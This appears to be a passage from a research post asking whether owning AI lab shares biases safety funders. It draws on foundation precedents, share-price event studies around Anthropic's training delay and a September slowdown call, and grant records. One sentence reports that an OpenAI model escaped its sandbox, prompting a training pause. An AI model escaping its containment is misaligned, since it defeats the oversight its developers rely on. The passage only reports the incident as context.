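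The Gates Foundation owned shares in several of the oil companies that burned off gas in the Niger Delta, including Shell, Exxon Mobil and Chevron. A Los Angeles Times investigation found that the foundation had at least $8.7 billion in companies that undercut its charitable work or behaved irresponsibly in other ways (*Gates Foundation Investments Often Don’t Jibe With Philanthropic Priorities*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2007). The foundation also had nearly $1.5 billion in drug companies that critics accused of keeping medicines from poor countries (*Turn and turn about from Gates Foundation on investments*, Alliance magazine). Piller's *Money clashes with mission* (2007), the second part of the investigation, described the foundation's investments in subprime mortgage lenders.

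The Gates Foundation first said it would review its investments, then published a statement, *Our Investments* (2007), saying it did not expect to change its approach. Its chief executive, Patty Stonesifer, wrote to the newspaper that it was "naive" to think stockholders could affect what companies do, according to *Questions for Gates Foundation, Nigeria Funds* (2007).

Stonesifer may have been right that selling the shares would not have cleaned the air in Ebocha, but for AI safety it matters more whether owning shares changes how the shareholder behaves. The reports give no evidence that the oil shares affected the foundation's grants. They had little reason to, because vaccinating children does not reduce an oil company's profits. Grants for a campaign to ban gas flaring would have been a better test, because a ban could reduce those profits.

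A closer parallel to donated lab equity emerged that May. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates Foundation Under Fire for Owning Berkshire Stock* (2007) describes another Los Angeles Times article, about Berkshire Hathaway shares that the investor Warren Buffett had given to the foundation. Berkshire owned part of PetroChina, whose state-owned parent company drilled for oil in Sudan, where the foundation did charitable work. The foundation acquired this conflict through Buffett's gift rather than by choosing to invest in PetroChina, and a charity given Anthropic shares would acquire a conflict in the same way.

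### Foundations that own whole companies

The most encouraging evidence comes from Denmark, where foundations control some of the largest companies. The best known is Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes drug Ozempic. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) uses Danish data to compare foundation-controlled companies with others.

Thomsen and his co-authors found that foundation-owned companies rarely change owners. These companies also replace their managers less often than other companies, borrow less, survive longer and score higher on an index of long-term thinking in finance, investment and employment. Low debt is particularly relevant because heavy borrowing helped to ruin the banks. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* explains that a foundation's charter obliges it to keep the company and help it survive. The foundation therefore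 has little to gain from a temporary rise in the share price.

Later research supports this. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a study of 28 countries in which foundation-owned companies scored about 8 percentage points higher than conventional ones on environmental, social and governance ratings.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. A founder who leaves a company to a foundation may already have been unusually prudent, and the company's habits may come from the founder. Foundation-owned companies may last longer partly because nobody can buy them, which isn't the same as taking fewer risks. Foundations that own companies have also helped pay for this research. Danish foundations funded the study by Thomsen and colleagues, under an agreement that guaranteed the researchers' independence, and the Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term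 Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* describes another project on the subject. Given the findings on drug trials, this funding deserves some weight, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

### How AI safety funders compare

The owners in these studies differed in how much they had invested in one company, how easily they could sell, and how much control they had. The table compares them with two groups of Anthropic shareholders.

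| Owner | Size of stake | Freedom to sell | Control over the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank chief executives | Typically eight years' pay in one bank | Older shares came free each year | Ran it |
| House members | Usually spread over several companies | Free | None, but voted on its rules |
| Gates Foundation, 2007 | Many companies, plus donated Berkshire shares | Mostly free | Very little |
| Danish foundations | Often most of their wealth | Charter obliges them to keep the company | Usually a controlling vote |
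| Anthropic's co-founders | About $20 billion each | Mostly barred until 2027 | 50.1 percent of the general vote, together |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's nonprofit | Several billion dollars | Probably barred until 2027 | Probably very little |

Of the lessons from the banks, the one about stake size applies most directly to AI labs. Bear Stearns collapsed even though James Cayne, its longtime CEO, had about $1 billion at risk. Each Anthropic co-founder has nearly 20 times as much at risk, which is a reason to be careful but doesn't make them good at spotting danger.

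Most bank chiefs seem not to have expected a crash at all, whereas many people who fund AI safety have worried about a catastrophe for years. Safety funders are therefore less likely to overlook the danger altogether, but they could still think it is further away than it is, or overestimate how well their own lab is handling it.

Freedom to sell will matter more after the lockups end. A long-serving Anthropic employee may soon be much like a Lehman executive, able to sell some shares while waiting to receive others. Private foundations could also start selling regularly. If a foundation had all its money in Anthropic and sold 5 percent of its remaining shares each year to pay for grants, it would have sold more than a sixth of them after four years, which was enough to make a reckless strategy profitable in the earlier example.

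Most funders have less control over a lab than bankers had over their banks. A foundation with a few percent of a lab can't decide how much risk the lab takes, so its shares matter mainly by affecting which research and policies it supports. The votes in Congress are better evidence about that kind of choice. But lawmakers could spend their shares' earnings on themselves, so the congressional results fit a co-founder who can revoke a pledge better than they fit Moskovitz and Tuna's nonprofit.

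The OpenAI Foundation looks most like the Danish foundations, since it controls the company whose shares it owns. Whether it would be as prudent depends on what it wants to preserve. A Danish foundation protects its company by keeping debts low and planning decades ahead, which also benefits the public when the main danger is bankruptcy. But a long pause in AI development could shrink OpenAI drastically, so a foundation that put the company's survival first would have a strong reason to resist a pause.

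## How share prices have reacted to AI safety news

If investors think a pause would make a lab less valuable, they should sell its shares when a pause starts to look likely. Share prices are therefore a way to test the claim that safety measures cost a lab's owners money. Anthropic has only a few weeks of public prices, because its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. For earlier events, the best evidence is the share prices of listed companies that sell chips to the labs or own part of them.

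### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a share's price. Researchers first use past prices to work out how the share usually moves with the market. They then calculate the abnormal return, R − (a + b × Rm), where R is the share's return on the day of the news, Rm is the market's return that day, a is the share's average drift, and b is the percentage the share usually moves when the market moves by 1 percent. If a is 0 and b is 1.5, the share should rise 3 percent when the market rises 2 percent. If it rises 7 percent instead, the abnormal return is 4 percent.

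Researchers then compare the abnormal return with the share's usual daily movements. A 4 percent abnormal return is large for a share that usually moves by 1 percent a day, but not for one that usually moves by 8 percent.

The method works only if the news surprised investors, because prices already reflect what they expected. Suppose investors see a 50 percent chance that a lab will announce a long delay costing it 10 percent of its value. The share price will already be about 5 percent lower. If the lab then announces a short delay costing 1 percent, the price will rise by about 4 percent, even though the delay is bad for shareholders.

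### The day Anthropic delayed its next model

On Monday 30 November, Amodei announced in a sequel to his September essay that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic's shares rose $14.57 that day, or 15.9 percent, to close at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A foundation whose Anthropic shares were worth $5 billion on Friday would have gained almost $800 million.

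AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose only 1.4 percent. If Anthropic's shares usually moved one for one with the Nasdaq, their abnormal return was about 14 percent. On its own, this would suggest that investors welcomed the delay.

But Anthropic's share price had been swinging sharply since the listing. The shares touched $75.61 during a fall on 24 November (Faisal, *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*, 2026) and rebounded after Thanksgiving (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026). Canelakes gives the first three closing prices, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic rises 6.1% after-hours as AI sector rallies* (2026) gives the price for 25 November.

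| Trading day | Closing price | Change | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | +17.1% from the $83 offer price | Opened at $111.50 |
| 20 November | $88.91 | −8.5% | |
| 23 November | $87.64 | −1.4% | Nasdaq up about 6% |
| 24 November | $81.91 | −6.5% | First close below $83 |
| 25 November | $82.79 | +1.1% | |
| 27 November | $91.88 | +11.0% | Nasdaq up 2.3% |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% | Delay announced, Nasdaq up 1.4% |

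The five daily changes from 20 to 27 November have a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points, so the jump on the 30th was about two standard deviations. With only five earlier changes for comparison, it needed to be about three standard deviations, or some 23 percent, to be statistically significant by the standard test.

Five days are also too few to show how Anthropic's shares usually move with the market. On two days before Anthropic announced the delay, the shares moved very differently from the Nasdaq. They fell on 23 November while the index rose sharply, and on the 27th they rose almost five times as much as the index. If the shares normally move one-for-one with the index, their abnormal returns on those days were about −7 and +9 percent.

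The timing on the 30th is another reason for doubt. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the delay by 9:07 a.m. in New York, 23 minutes before the market opened. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, put the initial jump at roughly 7 percent. *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives an opening price of $96.63, which was 5 percent above Friday's close. So about two-thirds of the day's gain came after the opening. Investors may have needed a few hours to digest an essay of more than 4,000 words, but they also had plenty of other news to react to.

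The Chinese financial site 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) linked a rise of nearly 9 percent in Anthropic's share price to market rumours that the company's November sales had beaten expectations. It also cited an analyst who expected annualised revenue to have grown by about 10 percent that month, from $81 billion at the end of October.

Nolan also reports that industry insiders had spent the weekend discussing a rumoured Anthropic breakthrough in using AI to break encryption, though some experts thought the claims overblown. Anthropic published four papers on cryptography that same Monday, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026). Investors might value a lab more for being able to do this kind of research, whatever its training schedule.

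Investors were buying other AI shares that day too. Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 7.4 percent after analysts praised its latest model, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). The cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks rose 10 percent, which could fit the codebreaking rumours, but two data storage makers also rose 10 percent.

One day's price change can't separate the effect of the delay from the effects of the other announcements in Amodei's essay. He said Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. He also proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. Lotz reports that Amodei wanted any federal law to let states pass stricter rules in most areas, which would give up one of the provisions in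 Anthropic's October draft bill that was best for its shareholders.

### Why six weeks is too short to measure

Even without the other news, the delay was probably too small to show up in the share price. If investors discount future profits by 10 percent a year, postponing all of Anthropic's profits by six weeks would cost shareholders about 1.1 percent of the value of those profits. If daily price swings were as large as in November, a researcher would need around 190 similar announcements to detect an average loss of that size.

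The actual delay to Anthropic's progress may be much shorter than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the decision would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A three-day delay to profits would cost shareholders less than 0.1 percent of the value of their shares.

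The delay could cost more if customers moved to a rival. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But even a 5 percent loss would be smaller than an ordinary day's movement in these shares, so the price can't show whether the delay was harmless or moderately expensive.

A long pause in AI development would have an easily visible effect on the share price. A 40 percent fall, for example, would be about five times the usual daily swing. Anthropic's investors have never had to price in such a pause, and Amodei's essay gave them little reason to expect one. He called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", which may have relieved some of them. A funder who took the price jump as proof that safety raises share prices would be generalising from a delay of weeks to one of years.

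Looking at a longer period doesn't help much, because more unrelated events affect the price. By 4 December, Nasdaq had announced that Anthropic would join its Nasdaq-100 index on the 21st, according to 第一财经's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026). Funds that track the index will have to buy the shares, which gives other investors a reason to buy first.

The swings continued on 4 December, when the shares reached a record $124.17 soon after the opening and then dropped to $114.44 by 9:47 a.m., according to *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻. In less than 20 minutes, shareholders lost about seven times what a six-week delay to all of Anthropic's profits should cost them.

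### What happened when lab leaders called for a slowdown

The September call for a slowdown is in some ways a better test, because it concerned the whole industry. Amodei published his first essay on a Saturday, and Altman and Musk supported him before markets opened on Monday 14 September. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded, but many of their suppliers and investors were.

The table combines closing prices from *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (The News International, 2026) with morning prices from *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). The figure for SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, comes from *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (凤凰网, 2026).

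| Company or index | Main connection to AI | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells AI chips | −3.3% |
| AMD | Sells AI chips | −4% |
| Micron | Sells memory chips | About −5% |
| SoftBank | Part-owner of OpenAI | −10% |
| Amazon | Sells computing power, part-owner of Anthropic | −1.6% (morning) |
| Alphabet | Owns Google DeepMind, part-owner of Anthropic | Almost +2% (morning) |
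| Microsoft | Sells computing power | +1.6% (morning) |
| Meta | Develops its own models | +1.4% (morning) |
| Nasdaq index | Mostly technology companies | −0.5% |

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg why the share prices of chipmakers and their customers might move in opposite directions. If AI keeps improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building data centres. If progress slows, they can stop building and collect the income from the ones they already have, but Nvidia loses the revenue it earned from their spending. This fits the argument that a slowdown could raise some labs' profits by making it cheaper to compete.

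Another analyst, Dan Ives, suggested that Meta and other developers could use a slowdown by Anthropic and OpenAI to catch up. Meta's shares would then rise because it could earn more of the industry's profits, and Anthropic's would presumably have fallen if they had been listed. The prices fit both explanations, although only Luria's explains why chipmakers' shares fell.

Other news could explain part of the fall. Roytburg points out that oil was climbing above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had reached 5 percent and investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. These pressures affect most companies, so the split between the shares of chipmakers and those of their customers is better evidence about the slowdown than the fall in chip shares alone.

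It is also unclear when investors first heard the news. Several researchers at leading labs, including an Anthropic employee who resigned, had given public warnings the week before. *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (郑, 2026) reports that Nvidia fell 8.3 percent over five trading days. More than half of that fall came before 14 September. If the warnings had already led investors to expect a slowdown, the price change on the 14th understates its effect. But if Nvidia was falling for other reasons, those may also explain some of the drop that day.

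Some analysts thought the market had overreacted. Luria noted that no lab had announced a halt to training. The research firm Bernstein argued that slowing down is different from pausing and that most demand for chips comes from running existing models, according to 财新网's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026). Investors may therefore have been pricing in a small chance of a drastic slowdown, and an actual one could affect share prices much more.

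The evidence on shareholders in the labs themselves is mixed. SoftBank's fall suggests that a slowdown would hurt them, but SoftBank also invests heavily in chips and data centres. Alphabet's shares rose, and it owns both a leading lab and a large stake in another. But its search and cloud businesses are so large that its share price is weak evidence of what investors thought its AI models were worth.

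The results are clearer on what funders might own instead of lab equity. A foundation that sold its Anthropic shares and bought Nvidia could still lose heavily in a slowdown, perhaps more than if it had kept them. The Nasdaq barely moved, which suggests that a broad fund is much less exposed to a slowdown.

### Pauses and laws that are harder to study

In August, OpenAI took a larger step than Anthropic had, after a model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused its most advanced training and shifted resources to safety. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its newest models. *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the company suspended its largest planned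 run for longer.

OpenAI had no public share price to react. If it had, investors would have been responding to the security incident as well as the pause that followed it. A fall might have meant that they disliked the pause, or that they had just learned how badly OpenAI controlled its models. The same problem affects any study of how share prices react to a lab's accidents.

Laws pose a different difficulty because investors can see them coming. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force more than three years later, after many drafts and votes. Each step slightly changed the odds that it would become law, so the share price reaction on any single day reflects only part of its effect.

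California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models test them for catastrophic risks. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Anthropic and OpenAI were both private then, so they had no public share prices that could react. Google and Meta were listed, but they earned most of their money from advertising, so even a costly rule on their AI models might not have visibly moved their share prices.

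### Why prices can't measure the risk of extinction

Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn, and investors can be wrong. Those who bought Bear Stearns shares at their peak in early 2007 didn't foresee its collapse a year later. So if a company's share price barely moves after news of a safety measure, it may be because the measure will cost the company little, or because investors haven't understood it or don't believe it will happen.

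Share prices are particularly bad at measuring the risk of extinction. Extinction would make cash as worthless as shares, so investors gain nothing by selling when that risk rises. Investors who sold chip shares in September after warnings about human extinction were probably more worried about lower chip sales than about extinction itself.

An event study can make safety measures look worse for shareholders than they are. A measure that cuts the chance of extinction from 10 to 9 percent raises shareholders' expected wealth even if it costs them 0.5 percent of their shares' value. But the lower risk also benefits holders of cash and other investments, so it doesn't raise the dollar price of the lab's shares. The price falls by 0.5 percent, and the event study measures only that loss.

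Share prices reflect the risk of an accident that would ruin a lab more accurately when the rest of the economy would survive it, because investors who sell in time get to keep their money. If a new testing rule makes such an accident less likely, the lab's shares should rise by the value of the avoided losses, minus the cost of the tests. A funder could learn something about the rule's effects from the price reaction, if investors understood the danger and little other news affected the shares that day.

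## What funders with lab equity have paid for

Share prices are evidence of what funders could lose from a safety measure. We can look for their response in grant records. If owning Anthropic shares biases safety funders toward the company, we would expect them to give generously to research and testing, which a leading lab can profit from, but little to campaigns for a pause. We would expect funders without shares to give more to those campaigns. So far, funders with shares have given little to pause campaigns, but so have most funders without shares.

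### Grants from Anthropic's shareholders

Moskovitz and Tuna give mainly through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that researches how to make AI systems do what people intend. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on controlling models that can't be trusted, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which measures AI progress.

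Of $28 million in technical grants from 2024, 68 percent (about $19 million) went to evaluations and benchmarks, according to an analysis cited by Longterm Wiki (2026). On policy, Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records $11.5 million over two years for a think tank that works on AI standards and international governance. None of these grants pays for a pause campaign. Coefficient's public database is incomplete, though. It omits even the Resolution grant, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

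Tallinn's giving is easier to examine because the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes it grant by grant. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists most of the $34.3 million it recommended he give in 2025. The table sorts these grants by each recipient's main work, but the percentages are rough because many recipients do several kinds of work.

| Main work | Amount | Part of total | Examples |
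|---|---|---|---|
| Policy research and advocacy | $11.3 million | 33% | AI Policy Institute, RAND |
| Technical safety research | $5.6 million | 16% | FAR AI, Timaeus |
| Testing and scrutinising labs | $2.4 million | 7% | Palisade Research, METR, SaferAI |
| Work for a ban | $1.6 million | 5% | Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Everything else | $13.4 million | 39% | Forecasting, biosecurity, journalism |

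The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, wants an international ban on developing superintelligence. Tallinn promised it $1.6 million, but nearly $1.4 million of that depended on other donors giving too. The list includes no grant to PauseAI or ControlAI, two groups that campaign to stop the most dangerous AI development.

### Grants from funders without a known stake

The best-known comparison is the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it digital coins worth about $665 million in 2021. In 2023 FLI published an open letter asking labs to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* recounts that in October 2025 FLI called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

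FLI does most of this campaigning itself. Manifund counts only eight outside grants in 2025, totaling $7.1 million. The largest were $2.3 million for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and $1.95 million for IASEAI, an association for safe and ethical AI. FLI is also an imperfect comparison because Tallinn helped found it.

Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, founded the Navigation Fund, which once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund reports that this seems not to have happened and that the figure is no longer on the fund's website. Neither Buterin nor McCaleb is known to own much lab equity, although private investors rarely have to disclose such holdings.

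The Astralis Foundation, which takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, is a more useful comparison. By August it had raised more than $60 million for 2026. It funds AI safety and governance work in Europe and international cooperation in Asia, including with China. In 2025, Tallinn also gave $400,000 to the Simon Institute and $336,000 to the Singapore AI Safety Hub, both of which Astralis names as grantees. Astralis's rule doesn't exclude outside investors in the labs, so some of its donors may also own lab shares.

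| Funder | Lab equity | Recent giving | Work for a pause or ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Its main funders' nonprofit holds Anthropic shares | $409 million in 2025, by Manifund's broader count | None among its largest grants |
| Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Anthropic | $34 million in 2025 | $1.6 million to MIRI |
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26 percent of OpenAI | No AI safety grants in 2025, over $130 million in preparation by June 2026 | None announced |
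| Future of Life Institute | None known | $7 million in 2025 | Runs its own campaigns |
| Navigation Fund | None known | Little sign of the planned $20 million a year | None known |
| Astralis Foundation | None known | Over $60 million raised for 2026 | None among the grantees it names |

FLI is the only funder in the table that makes stopping superintelligence a central part of its work, and it has no known stake in an AI lab. That fits the theory that owning shares discourages funders from supporting a pause. But Astralis's giving is similar to the shareholders', and one organisation is too few to establish a pattern.

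### Why pause campaigns get so little

Some supporters of a pause argue that funders' Anthropic shares have led them to steer the whole field toward research that labs can accept, and away from a pause, the one policy that might stop the labs. The funding gap is large. Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone is about 100 times what Tallinn promised MIRI in 2025.

Coefficient evidently thinks that lab equity could compromise its policy work. On 22 October it announced that, by default, neither it nor Good Ventures would keep a stake in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in. It donates the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation, which doesn't work on AI policy, so that Coefficient's AI policy grants stay independent of any financial interest. But this arrangement doesn't address the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz and Tuna's nonprofit already holds, unless the nonprofit gives them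 away too.

The law explains part of the gap. A US private foundation such as Good Ventures can't support candidates, and it pays a heavy tax on any grant earmarked for lobbying. Tallinn gives under fewer restrictions, and in 2025 he promised $772,000 to the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm. But the law doesn't explain why Good Ventures would avoid the subject of a pause. A foundation can pay for research on how a pause would work, or for a campaign to persuade the public that one is necessary, as long as the campaign doesn't ask people to support a particular bill. Moskovitz can also give his own money to lobbyists.

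A shortage of staff probably matters too. Coefficient says staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. Its AI grants averaged about $1.8 million in 2025, and a grantmaker who can give $70 million to one established group has little reason to spend weeks on a small protest movement. But Coefficient supports other small projects by helping to fund BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has made more than 1,200 small grants in 2026. It could presumably find a similar partner for pause campaigns.

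Funders may also avoid campaigners who could embarrass them. In October the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its support for the researcher John Wentworth because of public statements it found "objectionable, disturbing". The company that runs the fund's grant rounds says it won't recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Such a rule could easily exclude a protest group, whether or not the funder owns shares in AI labs.

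### Who chose to invest

Even if none of these explanations were true, a selection effect could produce the gap. Imagine 100 safety donors, of whom 50 think a careful lab can make AI safe and 50 want AI development to stop. Suppose 40 of the optimists and 5 of the donors who want a stop buy Anthropic shares, and nobody ever changes their mind. Only 5 of the 45 shareholders, or 11 percent, would then fund a pause campaign, compared with 45 of the 55 other donors, or 82 percent, even though owning shares had influenced no one.

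Something like this probably happened in 2021. People who thought building advanced AI was reckless had little reason to invest in a new company that planned to build it. The investors were people who knew the founders and believed in their approach.

Moskovitz and Tuna's giving before Anthropic was founded in 2021 supports this explanation. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy already preferred researchers and policy experts to protesters. Attributing the same preference in 2026 to the shares would require evidence that it has grown stronger.

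Selection can also hide an effect of owning shares. Tallinn was worried about human extinction long before he invested, so he may give more to support restrictive policies than an average donor does, even if his shares have made him warier of a pause. To measure any such effect, we would need to know how he would give if he held the same sum in cash, which we can't learn from a list of grants.

### Shareholders who back Anthropic's critics

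Tallinn signed FLI's pause letter in 2023, two years after leading Anthropic's Series A. According to Manifund's summary, his priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits for AI, liability laws, off-switches and veto committees. Most of these measures would probably lower the value of his shares. But signing a letter costs no money, and only about 5 percent of his 2025 grants went to work for a ban. The third that went to policy is better evidence that he funds work against his financial interest, because some of those groups lobby for rules that labs dislike.

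Tallinn's choice of advisers is also hard to reconcile with the idea that his shares have made him a defender of Anthropic. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, helped evaluate applications for him in 2025. In 2026 Tallinn and Moskovitz both put money into Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Its evaluators include Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. A funder who wanted to protect Anthropic would be unlikely to ask either man where to send money.

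SaferAI, which Tallinn funds, lowered Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. These downgrades are weaker evidence of independence, because even a slightly lenient assessor could have marked Anthropic down. An Anthropic researcher also sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on how it calculates the ratings. It would be a better check if an assessor with no money from Anthropic's shareholders scored the same labs on the same criteria.

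The clearest break came with *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) says in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety organised it. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures six days later.

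Anthropic's shareholders have paid for much of the Center for AI Safety's work. Open Philanthropy provided nearly half of the center's operating revenue between 2022 and 2023, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and Tallinn promised the center and its advocacy arm just over $1 million in 2025. The money didn't silence the center, but a group can criticise past funders more safely than those it will need next year, and the center may no longer depend on these shareholders.

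The signatures of Soares and Geoffrey Irving are more telling. Irving's organisation had received Coefficient's record $160 million grant only months earlier, so he had far more to lose by offending Anthropic's shareholders than most grantees do. But he already had the grant, and a small group still waiting for its first one might be less bold. The statement also attacks one company rather than calling for a pause, which would threaten every lab.

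### The accusation that the shares pay for alarm

Other critics make almost the opposite charge. In the September post about Good Ventures' stake, kevinnbass argues that the rise in Anthropic's share price funds warnings about AI, which create demand for regulation that suits Anthropic. kevinnbass describes a feedback loop in which, as the shares rise, safety groups have more money, their warnings get louder, and the evaluators who would enforce new rules grow too.

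Three days later, a Washington Examiner article on the same theme, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI's possible harms. A year earlier, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had already accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means bending rules to suit the company they are supposed to restrain. Fortune (2025) reports that the investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm had invested in Anthropic, defended the company as "one of the good guys".

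Coefficient's AI commitments have grown roughly sixfold since 2024, while the Anthropic shares have risen sharply in value. Coefficient gives other reasons for the increase, mainly that powerful AI may arrive within a few years. But it also says it is preparing the field for a wave of new donations, much of which would presumably come from Anthropic's founders and staff. Anthropic's success is therefore already encouraging safety groups to expand.

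The link between lab share prices and grants is weaker than kevinnbass suggests, because a rising share price doesn't automatically produce more grants, especially when the owner can't yet sell. In 2025, donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $200 million through Coefficient for all its causes, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Tallinn's funding through the Survival and Flourishing Fund hardly changed, from $34.3 million in 2025 to $34.1 million in the main round of 2026, even as Anthropic's value multiplied. He has also promised money elsewhere, including at least $5 million for a prize to encourage labs to inspect each other's security.

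Critics most often cite the Tarbell Center, which pays the salaries of journalists who cover AI at outlets such as *TIME* and *The Verge*. Tallinn promised it $783,000 in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that FLI funds Tarbell too. FLI has no known lab shares, and its chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic. FLI also pays for online videos about the dangers of AI, so owning shares can't be the only reason to fund this kind of warning. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told the Examiner that donors have no influence over what its journalists write.

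Spreading alarm about AI is also a risky way to raise Anthropic's share price, because funders can't control how frightened politicians become. Frightened politicians might require tests that Anthropic could pass easily, but they might also order a pause.

The two groups of critics disagree about whether shareholders fund too little opposition to AI or too much, but both expect Anthropic's shareholders to favour testing. The grants fit that expectation fairly well, since evaluation and policy research receive far more than work for a ban. However, a donor who sincerely thought testing was the most practical way to reduce the danger would spend money the same way.

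### Political donations

Companies and individuals can spend freely on politics, while foundations face limits. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. In October the group put a reported $3 million more behind Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress (Zhou, 2026, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*). Wiener wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

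These donations could easily be profitable. If a favourable law would add 1 percent to Anthropic's value, or $15 billion, a $40 million donation would pay for itself by making that law 0.27 percentage points more likely. The donations could equally be sincere. A careful leading lab can tolerate laws like Wiener's, so supporting them is weak evidence about whether Anthropic would put safety ahead of its share price.

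OpenAI's employees provide a better test than Anthropic's, who gave in line with their own leaders. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York who supported the right of states to make AI safety laws. But the OpenAI employees who donated most gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, according to *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026).

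Most of OpenAI's staff presumably own shares or rights to them. If shares made people defend their company's political position, these donors should have sided with Brockman. Employees of both companies favoured the same candidate, which suggests that their beliefs about AI mattered more than which shares they held. But these donors may not be representative, since the biggest donors are the employees who care most about politics, and colleagues who agreed with Brockman may have given nothing. Bores's position also threatened OpenAI's profits far less than a pause would.

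The protest inside OpenAI was part of the reason Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by technology executives and investors, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Curi also reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections by mid-October. The donors include Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and says he wanted to stop the AI industry from intimidating politicians. Like Anthropic, these donors support candidates who favour regulation. Campaigns for a pause seem to attract little political money.

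### What a comparison over time could settle

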